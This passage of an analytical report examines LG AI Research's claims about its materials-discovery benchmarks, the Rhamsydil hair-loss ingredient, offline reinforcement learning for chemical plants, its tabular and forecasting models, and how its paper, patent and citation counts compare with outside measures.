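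By October, MCFlow was third in this group overall and second among the relaxed entries. LG may have meant that category when it ranked MCFlow second, or Chemeleon2 may have overtaken it after July. With samples of 2,500, chance alone could easily produce MCFlow's lead of 0.6 points over OMatG, but not Crystalite's lead of 4.5 points over MCFlow. *Crystalite* (2026) describes the leading model as deliberately lightweight and much faster at generating crystals than more elaborate models.

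The group also matters, because a version of Chemeleon2 trained on a much larger dataset scored 62.4% for metastable crystals alone, according to *Orbitol*. The October ranking may have changed in November, when LeMaterial recomputed all the energy-based scores with corrected models.

MCFlow's 19.6% looks like a useful but modest improvement over a method with no generative AI. In the original tests, Betala and colleagues put random but chemically sensible combinations of elements into known crystal patterns, then used a quick model to keep those with favourable predicted energies. This method scored about 14%, but the scoring has changed since, so the comparison is rough.

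Any stable crystal counts in the benchmark. There is no target such as conductivity or strength, and nobody has to make the crystal. The results therefore can't support Han's claim that they put LG's AI among the world's best at discovering "practical new materials".

### EXAONE Discovery and Rhamsydil

LG introduced EXAONE Discovery in December 2022 as a platform that would read papers and patents and help solve scientific problems, with the structure recognition work as one of its core technologies. Financial News reported in *LG AI Research Registers AI Patent to Accelerate New Materials* (2026) that the laboratory registered a patent on it in early 2026. The patent covers the process from reading molecular structures in documents to designing new materials.

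Its best-known product is Rhamsydil (also spelled "ramsidil" and "Lamsidil" in English-language reports), an ingredient meant to prevent hair loss. LG AI Research announced that LG Household & Health Care, working with the laboratory, found it by screening more than 420,000 candidate compounds in a day. Nam reported LG's claim that such a discovery normally takes 22 months.

That is about five compounds a second, which is plausible for a model that predicts properties from structures. But the day covers only the screening. Someone still had to make or buy the chosen compound and test it. The speed of the search also doesn't show that this compound is better than one a chemist would have picked.

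LG says that Rhamsydil has shown "hair-loss prevention efficacy" without steroid-derived compounds, and that the research was on the programme of the World Congress for Hair Research. The announcement doesn't give the number of people tested, the comparison treatment or the size of the effect. A presentation at a specialist congress is some evidence that a study exists, but it is much weaker evidence than a published trial. In July 2026, LG was still preparing the ingredient for sale.

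LG displayed one other product alongside it, an immersion cooling fluid for data-centre computers that GS Caltex developed with the laboratory. In 2022 LG had also described searches for battery electrolytes and light-emitting materials for screens, with some candidates already in laboratory testing. Nam reported that the next step is a laboratory where robots run experiments and a model learns from each result before designing the next experiment.

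### Running a factory from old data

Two of the laboratory's three ICML 2025 papers are about reinforcement learning where trial and error isn't possible, as on a chemical plant. An agent can instead learn from the plant's records and then improve with a little careful practice. The laboratory's 2021 reinforcement learning paper dealt with a different problem, agents that waste time on detours.

Such an agent usually learns a value for each action, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. It updates its estimates towards a target:

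$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as before. The "max" is a problem because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, even if no operator ever tried it.

If operators always kept a furnace between 800 and 850°C, and output rose with temperature, a network trained on their records may extend the trend and predict even higher output at 1,000°C. The records contain no data at that temperature to correct the error, which then spreads into the network's other estimates.

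Hong (2026), in *Published Posts on LG AI Research Blog Introducing AAAI 2026 Papers*, identified PARS and OPT as two of the team's ICML 2025 algorithms. PARS, short for penalising infeasible actions and reward scaling, tackles the furnace problem. It teaches the network to give low values to actions far outside the possible range, so that its estimates fall beyond the data instead of rising. It also multiplies the rewards by a constant, which, combined with a standard technique for stabilising the network, helps the network tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. In simulated control tasks, PARS did better than earlier methods both when learning from records alone and after further practice.

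PARS is almost certainly the paper that ICML chose as a spotlight. According to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Papers Gain Recognition at Prestigious Conference* (2025), the spotlight paper was in the top 3% of submissions. The newspaper said the work was done with a doctoral student from Youngchul Sung's group at KAIST and involved learning from human operating data before adding new experience. OPT fits the newspaper's description of another paper, which adds a stage between learning from records and practising to make the switch less abrupt.

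In the remaining paper, each industrial task has its own agent, and the agents work together when necessary. According to Asia Business Daily, the laboratory applied this approach at LG Chem's plant in Daesan, where a naphtha cracker breaks an oil product into the raw materials for plastics. The newspaper gave no figures for output, energy use or safety, so it isn't clear what the plant gained or how much control the agents had.

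The same team presented two demonstrations at AAAI in January 2026. RAPID simulates groups of robots in warehouses and factories. Hong, who helped build it, says managers can use it to answer questions in minutes that used to take weeks, such as how much more a warehouse could handle with five extra robots. Because RAPID uses a common software interface, researchers can swap in different learning algorithms, or a planner based on a language model, without rewriting code.

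RL-Studio is for experiments with several stages of training. Most existing pipelines fix the order of the stages, with training on recorded data first and live practice second. RL-Studio lets researchers change the algorithm, the environment and the type of training at every stage. It includes PARS and OPT.

### Tables and forecasts

EXAONE Tabular makes predictions from tables of numbers, such as a production line's sensor readings. LG trained it on large amounts of synthetic data. It processes rows and columns directly, without first turning them into text as a language model typically would. The Investor reported that it reached a rating of 1,760 on TabArena, a public leaderboard, ahead of Google's TabFM at 1,749.

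These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An 11-point lead means that Tabular should win about 52% of head-to-head comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-11/400}}\approx 0.516$$

It came first, but the two are about equal in practice. LG also claims that Tabular cuts by 85% the time a factory needs to respond to model changes, but Nam reported that figure without a baseline.

EXAONE Forecast predicts how a quantity such as demand or price will change over time. LG says the model ranked first at forecasting data from unfamiliar fields without extra training, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. According to The Investor, LG Electronics already uses it to predict product demand, and LG Energy Solution uses it to predict raw material prices. LG's public evidence for both models consists of leaderboard positions and its own reports of use, and the announcement doesn't cite a research paper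 for either.

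## How much has it published, and how often is it cited?

LG says the laboratory published 363 papers at leading AI conferences between December 2020 and July 2026. Outside counts are much lower, partly because they cover fewer conferences. Citations are harder to establish because the public figures tend to combine the laboratory with LG Electronics or the whole group.

### LG's own totals

LG announced the first total in December 2021, at the end of the laboratory's first year. LG AI Research announced the latest total in July 2026, during ICML in Seoul.

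| Date of LG's figure | Period it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2021 | 18 |
| December 2023 | Since December 2020 | 151 |
| April 2025 | Since December 2020 | 234 |
| February 2026 | "Past 4 years" | 278 |
| July 2026 | Since December 2020 | 363 |

LG AI Research (2023) dated 78 of the 151 papers to 2023. Another 18 were from 2021, which leaves 55 for 2022, so output grew quickly over the first three years. The total then rose by 83 in about sixteen months, a slower rate than in 2023, and by 129 in the next fourteen months. Some of the later increase is due to timing, because CVPR meets in June and ICML in July, and the second period includes two rounds of each while the first includes only one.

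The February 2026 figure comes from LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026). It is 85 lower than the total LG announced less than five months later, but the different periods covered could explain the whole gap. The report covers 2025, so "past 4 years" most likely means 2022 to 2025, which leaves out the 18 papers from 2021 and everything from 2026. The other 67 papers would then have to come from the first half of 2026.

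Sixty-seven papers is a high count for half a year. On the same reading, the laboratory published 145 papers in 2024 and 2025 together, or about 72 a year, slightly fewer than in 2023. The conference calendar may partly explain the half-year count, because AAAI, ICLR, CVPR and ICML had all met or begun by early July, and LG counted 14 papers at ICML alone.

The choice of conferences may account for a little of the gap. LG included NAACL, where the laboratory won awards in 2024 and 2025, in its April 2025 total, but not among the nine conferences it named beside the figure of 278. If the 278 leaves out NAACL papers, the first half of 2026 was less exceptional than it looks. Workshop papers could also account for some of the difference, if LG counted them in only one total. LG didn't explain its rules for either.

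### What LG counts as a paper

LG's 18 papers from 2021 probably include workshop papers. Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Demonstrates Leadership with 19 Papers* (2023) gave the laboratory's NeurIPS totals as 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 19 in 2023. The 12 almost certainly include workshop papers, apparently five of them, and the 19 may be a similar mix.

LG AI Research had at least two papers at NeurIPS 2025, one on how well reasoning models express their confidence and one on WaRPAD, a detector of AI-generated images. The Korean internet company Naver announced 10 papers at the same conference (Naver, 2025).

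LG's ICML count is three papers for 2025 and 14 for 2026, though the 2025 figure is probably too low. Asia Business Daily described those three as papers on AI for industrial sites. ViLP, which tests whether vision models use the picture, was probably a fourth 2025 paper, and there may have been others.

LG also hasn't made clear whether the 363 includes demonstration papers, such as the two that Hong and his team presented at AAAI 2026.

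A count of whole papers also doesn't show how much of the work LG did. BiGGen Bench, with three LG authors out of 32, counts as one paper, and so does CEDe, the dataset of molecule drawings, with ten out of 11. If credit were split equally among authors, LG would get about 0.09 of a paper for BiGGen Bench and about 0.91 for CEDe.

### Patents

LG usually announces patent applications alongside papers, and these have grown even faster.

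| Date of LG's figure | Korean | International (PCT) | Other international | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 34 | 14 | Not listed | 48 |
| April 2025 | 120 | 108 | Not listed | 228 |
| July 2026 | 371 | 224 | 243 | 838 |

A PCT application is a single filing under the Patent Cooperation Treaty that lets the applicant seek patents in many countries later. One invention can therefore lead to a Korean application, a PCT application and several more abroad. The total more than tripled between April 2025 and July 2026, but 243 of the later applications belong to a category that LG hadn't listed before. Without them, the total rose from 228 to 595. The two earlier totals start in 2022, while the latest covers everything "to date".

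These are applications, so they don't show how many patents LG obtained or how many separate inventions there were. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American project that tracks AI research, avoids the second problem in its *Private-Sector AI Indicators* by counting all the filings for one invention as a single patent.

### An outside count

In September 2025, CEO Score, a South Korean corporate research institute, ranked companies by their number of papers at the "world's top three AI conferences". Alphabet, Google's parent company, came first with 820, followed by Microsoft with 414 and Meta with 385. Samsung was 12th with 59, Naver 30th with 25, and LG (LG AI Research and LG Electronics combined) 40th with 19, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Scores Perfect Marks in All AI Competitiveness Categories*.

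The newspaper didn't name the three conferences. An earlier CEO Score survey, from 2023, covered ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver AI Paper Acceptance, Google 5%*. If CEO Score used the same three again, it left out CVPR, AAAI and all the language conferences, where several of the laboratory's best-known papers appeared.

The newspaper didn't give the period either, but it was probably short. LG claimed 19 papers at NeurIPS 2023 alone, so several years of all three conferences should have produced far more, even without workshop papers. The laboratory's share may also be below 19, since CEO Score would have included LG Electronics' two ICLR 2024 papers if its period covered that conference.

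So CEO Score's count of 19 doesn't contradict the 363. It is better for comparing LG with other companies, because CEO Score presumably applied the same rules to all of them. By that count, Samsung had about three times as many papers as LG, and Alphabet had 43 times as many.

LG's publication count is closer to Naver's than to Samsung's, both in LG's own figures and in CEO Score's. Naver (2023) counted 72 papers at leading conferences in 2021, 107 in 2022 and 93 in 2023. LG's figures for the same years work out at 18, 55 and 78, so the gap narrowed from 54 papers to 15. The comparison is rough because each company chose which conferences to count.

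### How often do other researchers cite it?

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it as a reference. Adding up the counts for all of a laboratory's papers gives a total, but one famous paper can supply most of it. The h-index is less sensitive to this. With papers ranked from most to least cited, and $c_k$ as the citation count of the paper in place $k$, it is

$$h=\max\{k : c_k\ge k\}$$

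Suppose a laboratory has five papers with 100, 40, 12, 3 and 1 citations. The third paper has at least three citations, but the fourth has fewer than four, so the h-index is 3. If the top paper went from 100 citations to 10,000, the h-index would still be 3.

Both measures favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. They also depend on the database. Google Scholar, for example, includes many documents that more selective databases leave out.

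LG gave no citation total in the announcements that supplied its paper totals. CEO Score's 2023 survey credited LG with 26 citations, Samsung with 102 and Naver with 56. AItrics, a much smaller medical AI company, had 65, more than Naver. With numbers this small, a few widely cited papers can change the ranking.

For 2025, Asia Business Daily reported 315 citations for Samsung and 247 for Naver but gave no figure for LG. The scoring system makes it possible to work out an upper limit. CEO Score gave the best company in each of six categories 100 points and scored the others relative to it. Samsung came first in all six. If the points are proportional, LG's 19 papers, 400 registered patents and 529 patent citations account for about 108.5 of its 155.9 points. That leaves

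$$155.9-100\left(\frac{19}{59}+\frac{400}{1079}+\frac{529}{1347}\right)\approx 47.4$$

points for the other three categories, which are paper citations and two measures of AI staff. Even if every one of those points came from paper citations, LG could have had no more than 47.4% of Samsung's 315, or about 149.

| Company | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 59 | 315 | 5.3 |
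| Naver | 25 | 247 | 9.9 |
| LG (with LG Electronics) | 19 | At most about 149 | At most about 7.9 |

The true figure for LG is almost certainly lower, because it must have earned some points for staff. So Naver's papers were cited more often on average, while LG's could have been above or below Samsung's. These totals are small because they cover only three conferences and probably only recent papers. They omit much of the laboratory's work on language and vision, which appeared elsewhere.

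### Why the larger totals don't help

Databases list far more citations for LG as a group. Rankless' *LG (South Korea)*, which uses the open database OpenAlex, gives about 2,600 papers and 50,300 citations. Almost half of those papers are in electrical and electronic engineering, and the most common topic is thin-film transistors, the switches that control the pixels in a screen. COKI's *LG (South Korea)* gives 5,400 publications and 124,000 citations for 2000 to 2025. LG AI Research didn't exist for the first two decades of that period. Even if COKI's total included all 363 of the laboratory's papers, they would make up about 7% of it.

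Databases should be able to count the laboratory separately from other LG companies. Bioregistry's *LG AI Research (South Korea)* lists its identifier in the Research Organization Registry, a public register that databases use to tell institutions apart. But a database has to match each author's affiliation to the right entry, and an affiliation that gives only "LG" and a city could refer to any of several companies. A citation total for the laboratory would probably also include the EXAONE technical reports, which aren't conference papers.

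Honglak Lee's personal citation total does not measure how often LG AI Research's papers are cited. It includes papers he wrote before joining LG, which researchers still cite, so even its recent growth comes partly from work LG had no part in. It also leaves out every LG paper he didn't co-write.

### Highly cited papers

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which worked with ETO on its company data, ranked companies by how many highly cited AI papers they published over ten years. Samsung was 14th with 293 and was the only Korean company in the top 100, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Ranks 14th Globally in Highly Cited AI Papers*. Alphabet led with 3,374.

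LG AI Research had existed for at most half of those ten years, which was a serious disadvantage. The newness of its papers mattered less, because ETO calls a paper highly cited if it's in the top 10% of AI papers from the same year.

The ranking also favors organizations that publish more. By definition, about 10% of all AI papers are highly cited. According to ETO's company profile *Samsung*, 274 of Samsung's 3,125 AI articles from 2015 to 2025 were highly cited, or 8.8%. Samsung ranked 15th by number of highly cited papers, even though its share was slightly below average. A smaller laboratory could have a much higher share and still miss the top 100.

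Naver's absence from the top 100 is another reason for caution. By December 2023, it claimed more than 30,000 citations on Google Scholar and 347 papers at leading conferences since 2019. If all the citations were to those papers, they averaged about 86 each, so Naver probably had a good number in the top 10%. It may have fallen short of the cut-off, or ETO, which covers only several hundred selected companies, may not have tracked it. A company's absence from the top 100 is therefore weak evidence about its research.

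An ETO figure for LG would still need careful interpretation. ETO generally adds a subsidiary's papers to those of its parent company, so it could include LG AI Research's papers in LG's total without listing them separately. It also gives every institution on a paper full credit. Its count of papers at top conferences includes NAACL but not ICLR or Interspeech, both of which LG named in its February 2026 report.

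Changes to the data can also affect the counts. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT) listed 3,534 AI articles for Samsung in December 2024, about 400 more than the profile for 2015 to 2025. ETO last updated the company data in October 2025 and archived it in May 2026, so it won't include the 14 papers at ICML 2026 or their citations.

### Recognition for the models

EXAONE has had more international recognition than the paper counts might suggest. In 2025, Epoch AI, an American research group, added EXAONE 3.5 to its list of notable AI models. LG AI Research's *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"* (2025) gives the criteria as performance, a high citation rate and "other key factors". EXAONE 3.5 came out in December 2024, so it had little time to collect citations and probably qualified on other grounds. Digital Today reported that by early 2026 the list had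 five EXAONE models, the most from any Korean company.

Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also lists notable AI models. EXAONE 3.5 was the only Korean model on the list from 2024, alongside 40 from the United States and 15 from China, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025). For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 American models, 30 Chinese and five South Korean.

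South Korea's science ministry objected that Stanford had missed some Korean models. Digital Today (2026) reported that Stanford would raise the Korean count to eight, four of them from LG AI Research: K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE Deep and EXAONE Path 2.0, a medical model. A correction of that size, made at a government's request, suggests that these lists depend partly on which models the compilers know about.

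LG also reported more than 8.8 million downloads of EXAONE models by December 2025. Downloads are some evidence of use, although one person or automated system can download the same model many times.
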